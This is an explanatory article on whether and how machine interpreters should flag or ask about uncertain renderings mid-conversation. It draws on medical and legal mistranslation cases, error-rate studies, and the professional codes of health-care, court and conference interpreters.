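# Should a machine interpreter interrupt to flag uncertainty mid-conversation?

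## What can a machine interpreter do when it is unsure?

A machine interpreter translates speech between people during a live conversation. A patient speaks in Spanish, the system speaks an English version a moment later, and it then translates the doctor's reply into Spanish. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) distinguishes machine interpreting from other speech translation, such as dubbing a film, because nobody can revise the output before the listener acts on it and because the output has to keep a conversation going. OpenAI and Google both released such systems in 2026.

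A machine interpreter will sometimes have two or more plausible versions of what a speaker said or meant, and little basis for choosing between them. It can pick one and carry on. It can also soften its wording, show that it is unsure, or stop the conversation to ask, but each of these takes some time or attention from the people talking. Whether that is worthwhile depends first on what the interpreter is unsure about, because a speaker can resolve some doubts with a single word and can barely help with others.

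*Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States* (Flores, 2006) describes an exchange in a Boston emergency department. A 12-year-old boy, called Raul in the paper, came in with dizziness and a headache. His mother spoke no English, the doctor spoke little Spanish and no interpreter was available, so Raul interpreted. His mother explained that the week before he had had a lot of *mareo* (dizziness) but no fever, and that everyone on his father's side had diabetes. She said it scared her that he was *mareado, mareado, mareado*. The doctor asked Raul whether she was saying that he looked yellow, which in Spanish is *amarillo*. When Raul passed the question on, she answered that he had been *como mareado, como pálido* (like dizzy, like pale). Raul told the doctor she had said he was "like paralyzed".

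The doctor's question prompted the mother to correct the error at once, but her correction went wrong when it was interpreted back to the doctor. Suppose a machine interpreter had been in Raul's place.

### Two modes and two designs

Interpreters, human or machine, work in one of two modes. In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter waits until the speaker pauses or finishes a turn; in simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking. *Language, Interpretation, and Translation*, a paper from the US National Academy of Medicine, gives a consecutive example in which a doctor lists a drug's side effects and stops every few words for the interpreter to catch up. Consecutive interpreting takes longer but can be more accurate, because the interpreter has time to find the right wording and doesn't have to listen and talk at once. Simultaneous interpreters trail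 the speaker by two to five seconds on average, according to *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a review by Apple researchers of the literature on human interpreting. With a shorter delay they make mistakes because they lack context, and with a longer one they start to forget what was said.

How much a question disrupts the conversation depends largely on the mode. In consecutive mode, Raul's mother has stopped talking and it is the interpreter's turn, so a question to her adds one short exchange. In simultaneous mode, she has already moved on to the diabetes, so the interpreter has to interrupt her to ask.

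Engineers also build these systems in two ways. The older design is a chain, or cascade: one program transcribes the speech, another translates the text, and a speech synthesiser reads the translation aloud. The newer design is a single model that takes in speech and puts out speech. The chain's weakness is that each program treats its input as correct. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) points out that the translation step cannot repair a mistake in the transcript. If the first program writes *amarillo*, the second receives a well-formed sentence about a yellow boy. *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken factual questions in Telugu, contains the same kind of error in a chain that ends by answering a question instead of translating. The speech recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounds similar, which changed the model's answer from "fungus" to "heat".

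Single models avoid that handover, and on some tests they do much better. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), the single model Qwen3-Omni scored 0.838 on an automatic measure of translation quality, while a three-program chain scored 0.646. But when *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) compared systems on speech full of hesitations and restarts, the strongest ones worked from transcripts.

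The chain makes doubt easier to handle because it leaves a written record halfway through, where an engineer can check how confident the recogniser was in *mareado*. A single model need not produce one. OpenAI's developer guide *Build Live Translation Apps with gpt-realtime-translate* (2026) describes a transcript of the original speech, but a separate transcription model produces it, so the Spanish on the screen could read *mareado* when the translation model had worked from something else.

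### Where the doubt comes from

Sometimes the machine is unsure because it could not hear the speaker clearly. A trolley rattles past the bed, for example, and *mareado* and *amarillo* come out as about equally likely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) lists limitations that suggest how this happens. The system has trouble identifying the language when speakers have non-native accents or switch languages quickly, and it does not always filter out background noise. Asking the speaker nearly always settles a doubt about sound, because the mother knows what she said and can repeat it. One agency's handout for interpreters, *Recommended Interpreting Procedures* (2017), gives a set phrase for this: "May the interpreter have a repetition, please?"

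Asking someone to repeat a word doesn't help when the word was audible but has two meanings. A list of medical Spanish from Common Ground International translates *mareado* as both "dizzy" and "nauseous", and after the mother had said it three times, the doctor was no closer to knowing which she meant. She knows which she meant, so a question can still settle it, but the question has to give her the alternatives in other words, such as "Was his head spinning, or did he feel that he was going to vomit?"

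In the other direction, from English into Spanish, the difficulty is grammatical. When the doctor asks, "Are you dizzy?", the Spanish adjective is *mareado* for a boy and *mareada* for a girl, and the sentence must address the patient either familiarly or formally. The English sentence doesn't indicate gender or formality. The agency's handout lists keeping track of every speaker's gender as a must when interpreting into Spanish. A human interpreter in the room would look at Raul, and would also see that he was not yellow, but current systems, as Fantinuoli notes, work from the sound alone. The doctor could easily answer a question about gender. Someone who speaks only English may have no view on formality, so a clinic would do better to set a default in advance. Rewording often makes the gender question unnecessary. For example, a Spanish speaker can use the mother's own noun and ask whether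 the patient has *mareos* (dizzy spells), which is the same for a boy or a girl.

The remaining source of doubt is a missing term. English may have no word for what the speaker means. The usual example is *intoxicado*, which Florida hospital staff in 1980 took to mean "intoxicated". The medical interpreter Helen Eby told Michigan Public (2014) that it means only that a person has ingested something, which might be food, and according to a post on the BMJ site, English has no exact equivalent. In other cases the word exists but the system does not have it, as with a new drug or an unusual surname. OpenAI warns that its translation model sometimes puts in the wrong name, and developers cannot give the model a glossary. Asking the speaker only partly solves these problems. Raul's mother cannot supply an English word, but she can spell a name or explain what she means by a term, and the system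 can then translate the explanation.

All of this requires the system to detect its own uncertainty. If it gets a name wrong but assigns high confidence to it, it won't ask for clarification. How well a machine can estimate its own reliability is a separate problem.

### From guessing to handing over

Asking the speaker a question is one of the more disruptive things a system can do when it is unsure. The table lists possible responses, from least to most disruptive, to the mother's *estaba mareado*, which was heard clearly but could mean "dizzy" or "nauseous". A rendering is what the interpreter says in the other language for a given stretch of speech.

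| Response | In the clinic | Who learns of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | The doctor hears "He was dizzy." | Nobody |
| Wait for more speech | The system holds the rendering back until the mother has said more. | Nobody |
| Use a more general word | The doctor hears "He felt unwell." | Nobody |
| Hedge | The doctor hears "He was dizzy, or possibly nauseous." | The doctor, perhaps |
| Mark the doubt on a screen | The doctor hears "He was dizzy" and sees "nauseous?" beside the text. | The doctor, if looking |
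| Confirm | The system asks the mother, in Spanish, "Do you mean that his head was spinning?" | The mother |
| Ask the speaker | The system asks her, "Was his head spinning, or did he feel like vomiting?" | The mother |
| Tell both parties | Each hears, in their own language, that the symptom may be wrong. | Both |
| Hand over | A human interpreter joins by phone or video. | Both |

The order is approximate. Waiting does no harm in consecutive mode, where the speaker has finished, but it can be quite harmful in simultaneous mode, where the next sentence is already arriving. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes the product as balancing context against keeping up, while staying a few seconds behind the speaker. In Boston, a short wait would have helped with a doubt about sound. The mother said *mareado* three more times after the first *mareo*,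 so a system that waited would have had four chances to hear the word. The extra chances would not have helped with its double meaning.

A machine interpreter can use a more general word that is true on either reading. Conference interpreters do this routinely; Sperber and colleagues give the example of replacing "a spin dryer, a cooker and a vacuum cleaner" with "electrical appliances". This loses little in a speech about trade, but in an emergency department, "unwell" omits the symptom the family came about, and the doctor can't tell that it is missing. Fantinuoli's list of options also includes leaving out the doubtful words, which has the same drawback to a greater degree because none of their meaning is kept.

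Hedging at least lets the doctor know that something is uncertain, but it can leave open whose uncertainty it is. A doctor who hears "dizzy, or possibly nauseous" may well conclude that the mother is not sure. The literature on machine interpreting uses the word "approximately" for both the speaker's uncertainty and the machine's. In one example from Sperber and colleagues, a speaker mumbles that profits rose by "10 or 12 percent", and the interpreter conveys the speaker's vagueness with "approximately". Fantinuoli, sketching written instructions for a machine, proposes the same word for when the *machine* has a low confidence score, which is its numerical estimate of how likely its output is to be right. A listener who hears only "approximately" cannot tell which is meant. A safer hedge makes the source of the doubt clear, as in another example from Sperber and colleagues: "Speaker may have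 said 'revenue'."

That sentence is a flag, meaning any signal to one or both parties that a rendering may be wrong, whether or not it interrupts the conversation. A mark on a screen is a quieter flag. A machine has an advantage over a person here because it can display text while it speaks, but this doesn't help if the doctor is looking at the patient, as doctors should during a consultation.

An unsure system can turn to the speaker in two ways. It can make a clarification request, which asks what she said or meant, or a confirmation, which offers one reading for her to accept or reject. The Boston doctor's yes-or-no question was a confirmation. It worked even though the reading was wrong, because "yellow" was so far from what the mother meant that she had to correct it. A confirmation that only repeated *mareado* would have gotten a sincere yes without settling anything. A system that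 asks a question under bad conditions also has to interpret the reply under the same conditions. In the mother's reply, *pálido* came out as "paralyzed".

The options at the far end of the range are to tell both parties about the problem and let them sort it out, or to hand over to someone better equipped. DeCamp, in *When Intoxicado ≠ Intoxicated*, recommends that medical staff who use translation software be ready to turn to trained human interpreters for critical information. This assumes that a trained interpreter is available, and Raul was interpreting because none was.

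A system does not have to try these responses in order. Sperber and colleagues, drawing on a standard handbook, report that human conference interpreters choose a response according to how important the uncertain content is. If it is a minor detail, they generalise. If it is important, they ask the speaker where they can, usually in consecutive mode, and otherwise admit that they missed it. When failures accumulate, for example because the sound is poor, they warn the audience or decline to continue. By that rule, a system unsure about *mareado* should ask immediately, because the word is the main complaint of a boy with a family history of diabetes.

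### What current systems do

In practice, most machines use only the options in the top rows of the table. Fantinuoli writes that when the input is doubtful, current systems typically give the most probable output, regardless of the risk of misleading someone. The listener hears a fluent sentence with no sign that anything was uncertain. These systems have no recovery strategies and no way to decide when to use one.

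Fantinuoli's paper argues for a research programme and does not count how often this happens, but older tests and manufacturers' documentation also suggest that it does. In 2017 DeCamp typed *intoxicado* into Google Translate and got "intoxicated", the most likely English word given past translations. The tool also listed "poison" as a secondary translation, but such alternatives disappeared when developers built Google Translate into another product. The translation methods of 2017 are long out of date, but tools still tend to pass on one answer and drop the alternatives. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live translate* lists only translated speech and a transcript as outputs of the company's current live translator, and the model cannot call on other software.

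Researchers and companies have built speech translators that ask questions, so the technology allows it. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), the company's voice assistant can now tell a user "I'm having trouble with that right now" where it might once have failed silently. The translation model released the same day can't do this because it has no turn of its own in the conversation. For a two-person call, OpenAI's *Realtime translation* tells developers to open one session in each direction and play each session's output only to the listener. In the emergency department, the session translating the mother's Spanish into English would speak only to the doctor, so it could not ask the mother anything.

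## What happens when a machine interpreter guesses and says nothing?

A silent guess does harm only if it is wrong, and how much harm depends on what the listener does next and whether anyone notices the error first. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because clinicians who cannot get an interpreter already use translation apps. Researchers at the University of Limerick reviewed the use of Google Translate with refugee and migrant patients. According to Pulse's *GPs warned against relying on Google Translate amid lack of interpreters*, they described AI as an increasingly common "pragmatic alternative" but warned that it could put patients at risk.

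### How often machines get it wrong

Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) report the worst recent figures in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*. They took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded outpatient visits, with every "um" left in. An investigator read each passage into the phone app, which translated it into six languages, while trained medical interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the originals then translated everything back into English. A clinician judged whether the mistakes mattered medically, without knowing which versions came from the app. The app made medically important mistakes in 28 of its 84 renderings (33.3 percent), and the interpreters made them in 4 of their 84 (4.8 percent). In one serious error the paper cites, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you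 don't have a headache every morning."

The app made serious errors in 4 of 28 Spanish and Vietnamese renderings, but in 24 of 56 in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. The human interpreters' error rate is less reliable than it looks, since three of their four serious errors came from one Amharic interpreter. The alternative to the app is also not always a trained interpreter, and in one Boston case it was a 12-year-old. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, a review, reports that 77 percent of errors by untrained interpreters had clinical consequences, compared with 53 percent of errors by professionals.

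The one-third figure makes errors sound more frequent than they were, because the passages averaged 78.5 words and a single serious slip made a whole passage count as wrong. Hampers, Thieme and Hampers counted errors by the word instead in *Artificial Intelligence as a Language Barrier Application*. They had ChatGPT 4.0 interpret between English and Spanish in ten simulated visits to a children's urgent care clinic, and a certified interpreter found 23 errors in 3,597 words. Three of those could have affected care, or about one every 1,200 words, and the clinician cleared up all three during the visit. Google's app, counted the same way, made at least one potentially serious error every 235 words. ChatGPT had an easier job, though, because everyone typed and a second copy of ChatGPT played the patient, so it didn't have to handle accents or make out speech.

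The translation model probably accounts for part of the difference. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, recorded 20 real heart and lung consultations in Taiwan. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 translated exchanges from 0 to 5. The median was 5 for GPT-4o and 2 for both Google Translate and UD Talk, a captioning app that relies mainly on Google's translation technology. Google Translate worked from typed transcripts, while a research assistant read the same words aloud to UD Talk, but their Japanese was identical for 87 percent of utterances. So mishearing can't have caused many of UD Talk's errors, at least with someone reading from a script. The ratings are a poor guide to typical error rates, because the researchers chose the 40 exchanges and left out any that all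 three systems translated identically.

One machine interpreter came close to certified human interpreters on scripted speech between English and Spanish. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an app built at the researchers' own institution, UTHealth Houston. Native speakers acted out 33 lines from ear, nose and throat consultations, and nine bilingual clinicians scored recordings of the interpretations from 1 to 5. The app averaged 4.70 for preserving meaning, and the human interpreters averaged 4.82. The app also came close on medical terminology, and both differences were within the margin that the researchers had set in advance. It did worse on clarity and on every measure of voice. A high average can still include one dangerously wrong line, and the script left out the interruptions and half-finished sentences of a real visit. Still, the app cost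 3 or 4 cents for ten minutes of conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for a human interpreter by phone or video. The developers designed the app to bring in a human when its confidence is low, but the study did not test that feature.

Results for written translation are often better still. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), four leading models translated 22 medical documents into eight languages and back. Every model averaged above 0.92 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole scored about as well as Spanish. Newer models may have closed the gap between languages that Feinberg and colleagues found, or the automatic score may miss errors that a clinician would catch. Human checks of discharge instructions give some reason to suspect that the score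 misses errors. The review *Beyond translation* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90 percent of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese, but up to 6 percent of the sets of instructions in Russian contained a potentially harmful error. Documents are also easier to translate than conversation because they contain no hesitations or background noise, and someone can correct them before the patient sees them.

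Few researchers have measured machine interpreters at work in emergency departments. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (2026) stated that nobody had yet tested AI tools for real-time interpreting, which is too strong. In the Irish Times column *Lost in translation*, Emerson (2026) called AI translation a "good news story" and argued that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The newspaper tags the column with St James's Hospital in Dublin, which has sought a tool for urgent needs and for short appointments with quick questions about medical history, according to Echo Live's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*. An opinion column cannot establish how often such a tool makes mistakes, but a trial in Melbourne might. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin,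 2026) describes a real-time system in ten languages, in a health network where 45 percent of patients speak a language other than English at home.

### Errors that people acted on

In September 2017 a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and used Google Translate on a laptop to ask, "Can I search the car?" The Spanish came out as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post for working interpreters, reports that in June 2018 a federal court ruled that he had not clearly consented to the search and threw out the evidence. The Spanish was grammatical, and a yes made sense as an answer to either question, so nothing in the exchange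 showed that the two men were talking about different things.

Translation failed more visibly during a Pennsylvania traffic stop in December 2018, when a trooper and the driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone back and forth. Google Translate left some of the driver's longer answers untranslated, and one came out as something about "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat." The trooper had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his vehicle, but he kept going despite these clear signs of failure until he had what he took for consent. An appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence in 2021.

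Another of the post's cases involved writing, so there was no conversation to interrupt. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with a caption that amounted to "good morning". Facebook's translation software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". People usually rely on context to spot a bad translation, but the photograph made this one more believable because attackers had used bulldozers before. Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. According to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original.

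The post's writer has a professional interest in such stories, and the software is now eight or nine years old, but the rulings still show that a court's decision can depend on one verb.

In a hospital, an interpreting error that no one notices can end up in the patient's record. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, on simulated visits containing 20 planted interpreter errors. Eleven errors reached one scribe's notes and 12 reached the other's. Errors in interpreting the patient's words were the most likely to carry over, with one scribe including eight of the ten and the other including all ten. The next doctor to read the notes would take these errors for what the patient said.

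### Why the people talking rarely notice

Catching a mistranslation usually means comparing the translation with the original, and people who need an interpreter can't do that. Raul's mother could not understand the English version of what she had said, and the doctor had little way of checking it against her own words.

The voice gives no sign of a mistake either, because a speech synthesiser reads a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) calls this the "confidence illusion" and gives an invented example. A patient uses an idiom for tightness in the chest, the machine renders it as "discomfort" rather than "pressure", and the doctor puts off further tests. Patients often report discomfort, so the doctor has no reason to query the word. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual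 healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) makes a similar point about written instructions, which can be highly readable and still get a dose wrong.

Listeners may rely on delivery more than they should. Clinicians rated LingualAI only 0.13 points below the interpreters on meaning but 0.61 below on their confidence in using it clinically, a gap much closer to those they reported for the voice. If people are cautious because the voice is stilted, they may become less careful as synthetic voices improve, even if the translations don't.

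Evidence from real consultations is hard to interpret. In *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication* (2024), health professionals used a voice translator in 52 consultations across 13 languages. They said they had achieved their goals in 43 but were satisfied with the communication in only 28. Feinberg and colleagues take this gap as a sign that clinicians may overestimate how well such conversations go. It could equally mean that the clinicians noticed problems, since some complained of poor translations and slow progress. Nobody checked the translations for accuracy, so these figures don't show which reading is right.

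A Toronto test came closer to measuring which errors people catch. In *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues (2025) staged a visit about a feverish child in five languages, using the early 2023 version of Google Translate. A professional interpreter played the parent and a clinician played the doctor. The app showed each speaker a transcript of their words in their own language, and they checked it as they went. If it was wrong, they repeated themselves, up to twice. The app misinterpreted 89 of the 545 paragraphs of dialogue, which were split evenly at 109 per language.

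| Language | Misinterpreted | Caught and corrected | Caught, not corrected | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| French | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Urdu | 22 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Arabic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mandarin | 17 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| All five | 89 | 39 | 16 | 34 |

The speakers caught 55 of the 89 errors, or 62 percent. They could catch an error only if it showed in the transcript, as when the app took the English words "little one" for "Italy won". They missed errors that arose in translation. A French sentence meaning that the child was pretty congested appeared correctly on the screen, but the app translated it into English as "he is really pissed off".

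Ordinary users would probably catch fewer errors. These speakers knew both languages, knew they were testing the app and read every line, which a worried parent may not do. But the test didn't account for a listener's common sense. One Urdu sentence about two or three extra diapers came out as "between one and 2000 diapers", which any doctor would question. A doctor would be less likely to question some of the Spanish errors, in which the app confused *si* ("if") with "yes".

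### How many errors a question could have fixed

Most of these studies count errors but don't examine whether anyone could have corrected them during the conversation. The Toronto figures allow a rough estimate. Repetition fixed 39 of the 89 misinterpretations, so a machine that had detected the same problems and asked the speaker to repeat the statement might have fixed about 44 percent. Another 16 remained after two more attempts, so asking for repetition would only have added delay in those cases.

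For the remaining 34, the app had transcribed the words correctly, so hearing them again would not have helped. Rewording sometimes helped. The French sentence was translated correctly without *vraiment* ("really"), and in Urdu and Mandarin the app turned "drinking" into "drinking alcohol" but had no trouble with "feeding". A question about meaning could have prompted that kind of rewording.

However, Brandenberger and colleagues relied on people to spot the errors, whereas a machine that asks questions has to spot them itself. The Kansas trooper could have explained in a few seconds that he wanted to look inside the car. But to ask him, the software would first have had to detect that its translation of "search" was uncertain, and it may have assigned high confidence to *buscar*.

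## When do human interpreters stop a conversation to ask?

Human interpreters also have doubts about what they heard or what it meant, and their professional bodies have written rules for handling these doubts. Every code discussed here allows an interpreter to stop the conversation and ask. The codes differ on who must agree to the interruption and on whether another person's confusion justifies one.

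The US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) writes national rules for hospital interpreters. Its current version is the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), and it has drafted a revision with a companion guide, *Prompts and Examples*. Each state can set its own rules for court interpreters. The table includes Washington Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021), Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary*, and Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021).

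| Code | Reasons to speak up | Whom the interpreter addresses | How the interpreter marks their own words | What the interpreter must not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCIHC, 2005 standards | Not understanding; an unfamiliar technical term; a speaker who goes too fast | Everyone present | Says "I, the interpreter" | Add, omit or substitute anything; give health advice |
| NCIHC, draft revision | A word that is unfamiliar, unclear in context or not heard; signs that a listener is confused | The speaker, while keeping everyone informed | Makes clear that they are speaking for themselves | Settle a misunderstanding on the parties' behalf |
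| Washington Courts | A word that is unfamiliar, missed or forgotten; an ambiguity that blocks the rendering | The judge, then the speaker | Third person: "the interpreter" | Guess, explain or offer two renderings |
| Nevada Courts | Being unable to understand or express something; noise; fast speech | The court | Makes clear that they are speaking for themselves | Explain without permission; give legal advice |
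| Indiana Courts | Not understanding; noise; wording that may confuse the listener or turn ambiguous in translation | The court; the judge decides what happens next | Third person | Infer what a speaker meant; simplify |

The agreement between Nevada and Indiana is weaker evidence than two separate judgements would be, because both codes share passages with the *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, a template for state courts. One shared sentence tells interpreters to ask the court's permission before they explain a language problem, so the two states are repeating one advisory group's view.

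### Hospitals

When a hospital interpreter asks a patient a question, the doctor can't follow the conversation. NCIHC's 2005 standards address this by having the interpreter first announce the question to everyone, in a sentence that begins "I, the interpreter, did not understand". In the Boston emergency department, a trained interpreter would have told the doctor in English, and Raul's mother in Spanish, that they needed to ask about a word. The interpreter would then have asked the mother what she meant by *mareado* and put her answer into English. The doctor would have known that the interpreter was unsure about the word and that the mother was sure of what she had seen.

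The 2005 standards mention this kind of request only as an example, mainly under the interpreter's general duty to be open about what they are doing. NCIHC's *A National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* (2004), the ethical code behind those standards, does not mention it in its nine principles. While drafting the code, the council sent about 2,500 surveys to working interpreters and got 500 back. The respondents largely agreed on the principles but disputed the explanations of how to apply them, so the council moved the explanations into a companion document. Interpreters who agree that they should be accurate can still disagree about when that means speaking up.

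The draft revision has a separate standard for clarification, which says interpreters should ask when they meet an unfamiliar word or when the context leaves a word's meaning unclear. The guide suggests that interpreters ask themselves, "Am I fully confident I understand what was said?" It offers such questions as aids to judgement and pairs this one with another about whether a quick clarification would help. An interpreter who stopped whenever the answer to the first question was no would stop very often. The guide's examples are small requests, such as asking a doctor to spell a drug's name.

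In a harder example, a doctor at a family meeting about a patient's end-of-life care uses the phrase "comfort measures only". The interpreter asks whether this means stopping curative treatment, starting hospice care or concentrating only on pain relief. The interpreter heard the phrase clearly and knows every word in it, but is unsure what the doctor means by it. The question could matter a great deal, because the family might agree to pain relief without realising that treatment was going to stop. But the doctor may have chosen a gentle phrase deliberately, and now has to be blunter at a painful moment.

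The draft also lets interpreters step in when they have no doubt themselves but the listener seems confused, though it discourages doing so too early. NCIHC's *Supplements*, a further set of notes on the draft, advises interpreters to consider whether the parties would resolve the problem themselves if the interpreting continued. In Boston, the mother had already given a correction in answer to the doctor's own question, and a competent interpreter would only have needed to pass it on.

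Under the 2005 standards, an interpreter who steps in still never gives a patient health advice and sends such questions to the doctor. The *Supplements* describe an interpreter who wonders whether a patient can safely take two blood thinners. The interpreter asks the doctor, then interprets the question for the patient so that both know what was said.

The two versions also treat an interpreter's own mistakes differently. The council's 2005 example was an interpreter who leaves out an important word and corrects it as soon as possible. The draft asks interpreters to weigh how important the mistake is and choose a good moment to correct it. This is part of a larger change. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes interpreting as a "practice profession", like nursing or teaching, whose members judge each situation by its likely outcome instead of following fixed rules. This approach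 suits interruptions, since the same question may be harmless while a doctor takes a medical history and harmful during an emergency procedure. But it also makes it harder to say afterwards whether an interpreter should have asked.

The council does not appear to have adopted the revision yet. The front page of NCIHC's *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* still says that readers' feedback will shape a final version. In early December 2026, the home page carrying NCIHC's *Mission Statement* announced a board election and some awards but no new code. An InterpreterEd class listing describes the revised code as "released in fall 2025", and the instructor, Cynthia Roat, sits on the council's board, but she was probably referring to the draft.

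### Courts

In court, the interpreter's English goes into the record, and jurors use it to decide whether they believe a witness. Interpreters speak as the witness, so "I" means the witness. If an interpreter said "I didn't understand the question", the jury would take it as testimony. Washington Courts therefore have interpreters call themselves "the interpreter" whenever they speak on their own behalf. Washington Courts also have interpreters address the judge, even if the problem is with a lawyer's question, to keep them out of the dispute between the two sides.

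The interpreter's next step depends on the problem. If a word is unfamiliar, the interpreter tells the judge that they need a dictionary, and asks the speaker only if the dictionary doesn't help. If they missed or forgot some words, they ask for a repetition. People asked to repeat themselves tend to explain what they meant instead, so the interpreter instructs the witness to repeat exactly what they said without explaining it. If only one word is missing, the interpreter asks about that word alone, for example whether a lawyer said "did" or "did not". A narrow question is less likely to add new material to the testimony.

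Interpreters are expected to ask about an ambiguity when the other language forces a choice, so the same English sentence may require a question in one language but not in another. To interpret "nurse" into Russian, the interpreter has to know whether the nurse is a man or a woman. But "Where did the car hit you?" may refer to a place on the road or a part of the body, and if the other language allows the same double meaning, the interpreter keeps it. Lawyers sometimes ask ambiguous questions on purpose, and objecting to them is the opposing lawyer's job.

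Washington Courts also forbid interpreters to hedge by giving two versions. If a witness used a single word for glasses, the interpreter must not say "eyeglasses or spectacles", because jurors may conclude that the witness hesitated. In a clinic, "dizzy, or possibly nauseous" could likewise make the patient seem hesitant. To show how much a single word can matter, the Washington manual cites a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer on memories of a car accident. When the question said the cars had "smashed" into each other, people tended to estimate higher speeds, and they recalled broken glass that was not there.

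In Washington, interpreters tell the judge what they need. Under Indiana Courts' rules, interpreters report the difficulty, and the judge decides whether to order the speaker to repeat, rephrase or explain. Indiana's procedure gives the interpreter less control over the conversation but adds a step each time.

Washington and Indiana also disagree about a confused witness. Washington Courts leave it to the witness or the lawyer to address a question the witness doesn't understand. Indiana interpreters may not simplify the question either, but they must tell the court if its wording may confuse the person they are interpreting for, particularly when that person's language has no equivalent for a concept. Nevada Courts tell interpreters to speak on their own initiative only when accuracy requires it. They also tell interpreters to request a short recess to study unfamiliar terms if an unexpected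 expert witness uses them, which may well prevent many smaller questions later.

Interpreters also interrupt to correct themselves. Washington Courts require this only for a substantive error, meaning one that could affect the outcome of the case. In their example, later testimony reveals that a word the interpreter had rendered as "clock" should have been "watch". Interpreters often work in pairs, and when the one who is listening notices a possible error by the other, they first wait to see whether anyone else catches it. If nobody does, they ask the judge for a moment to confer, without announcing that anything is wrong. If the two then agree that the rendering was right, the court has lost a little time but has no new reason to doubt the testimony.

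An interpreter cannot ask a recorded speaker to clarify. Washington Courts say that even experienced interpreters should not interpret recordings on the spot, because of poor sound and overlapping speech. They say the court should have a transcript and a written translation prepared beforehand. If a judge orders on-the-spot interpretation anyway, the interpreter complies but states on the record that they cannot guarantee accuracy.

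### Conferences

A conference interpreter usually sits in a soundproof booth while someone addresses a hall, and has little chance to ask the speaker anything. Sperber and colleagues report an order of steps for this setting, taken from a 2002 handbook by the interpreter Roderick Jones. The interpreter first tries to render the speech exactly. If that isn't possible, they generalise minor details, and ask about important ones or admit failure. If conditions stay bad, they give a warning or refuse to continue.

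Court interpreters must not generalise, even about minor details. Washington Courts give them no discretion to decide which parts of a statement matter, and require them to keep even repetitions and false starts. If a witness says "I, I, I didn't see it", the interpreter must keep the hesitation in English. A jury may need exactly the detail that an interpreter considered minor, whereas a conference audience mostly wants the speaker's argument.

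The settings also differ in how interpreters should handle a speaker's mistake. If a speaker says "million" when the context makes it obvious that they meant "billion", Jones says a conference interpreter may correct it silently, because the audience would otherwise blame the interpreter and stop trusting the rest of the interpretation. Washington Courts recognise the same risk to the interpreter's reputation but still require the interpreter to repeat the mistake, because it is part of the evidence. In hospitals, the NCIHC draft lets the interpreter check with the patient. If a patient speaking a second language says something they don't seem to mean, the interpreter can repeat it in the patient's first language so that the patient can confirm or change it before the doctor acts on it.

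Jones's is the only one of these sets of rules that ranks the possible responses by how much is at stake, but it is a rule of thumb from one branch of the profession. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on writing about conference interpreting and that scholars of interpreting disagree about how readily interpreters should correct a speaker.

### What interpreters do in practice

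The rules only work if interpreters know when they are in doubt, and often they don't. The Washington manual describes a 1998 pilot study in which Barbara Moser-Mercer and colleagues counted the errors of meaning that experienced conference interpreters made over an hour. The interpreters made 11 in the first 15 minutes, then 16, 24 and 32 in each later quarter of the hour. The errors began well before the interpreters noticed them. Interpreters can't ask about mistakes they are unaware of, which is one reason courts use pairs who switch about every 15 minutes during simultaneous interpreting.

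Recordings of interpreters at work show that they also depart from the codes in ways that have little to do with doubt. For *The interpreter as institutional gatekeeper* (2000), Brad Davidson studied Spanish-speaking patients at a California hospital clinic. The interpreters there often answered patients' questions themselves instead of passing them on, so the doctors could not tell what they had missed. The interpreters were helping to keep short appointments on schedule, and they steered patients back to what the doctor had asked.

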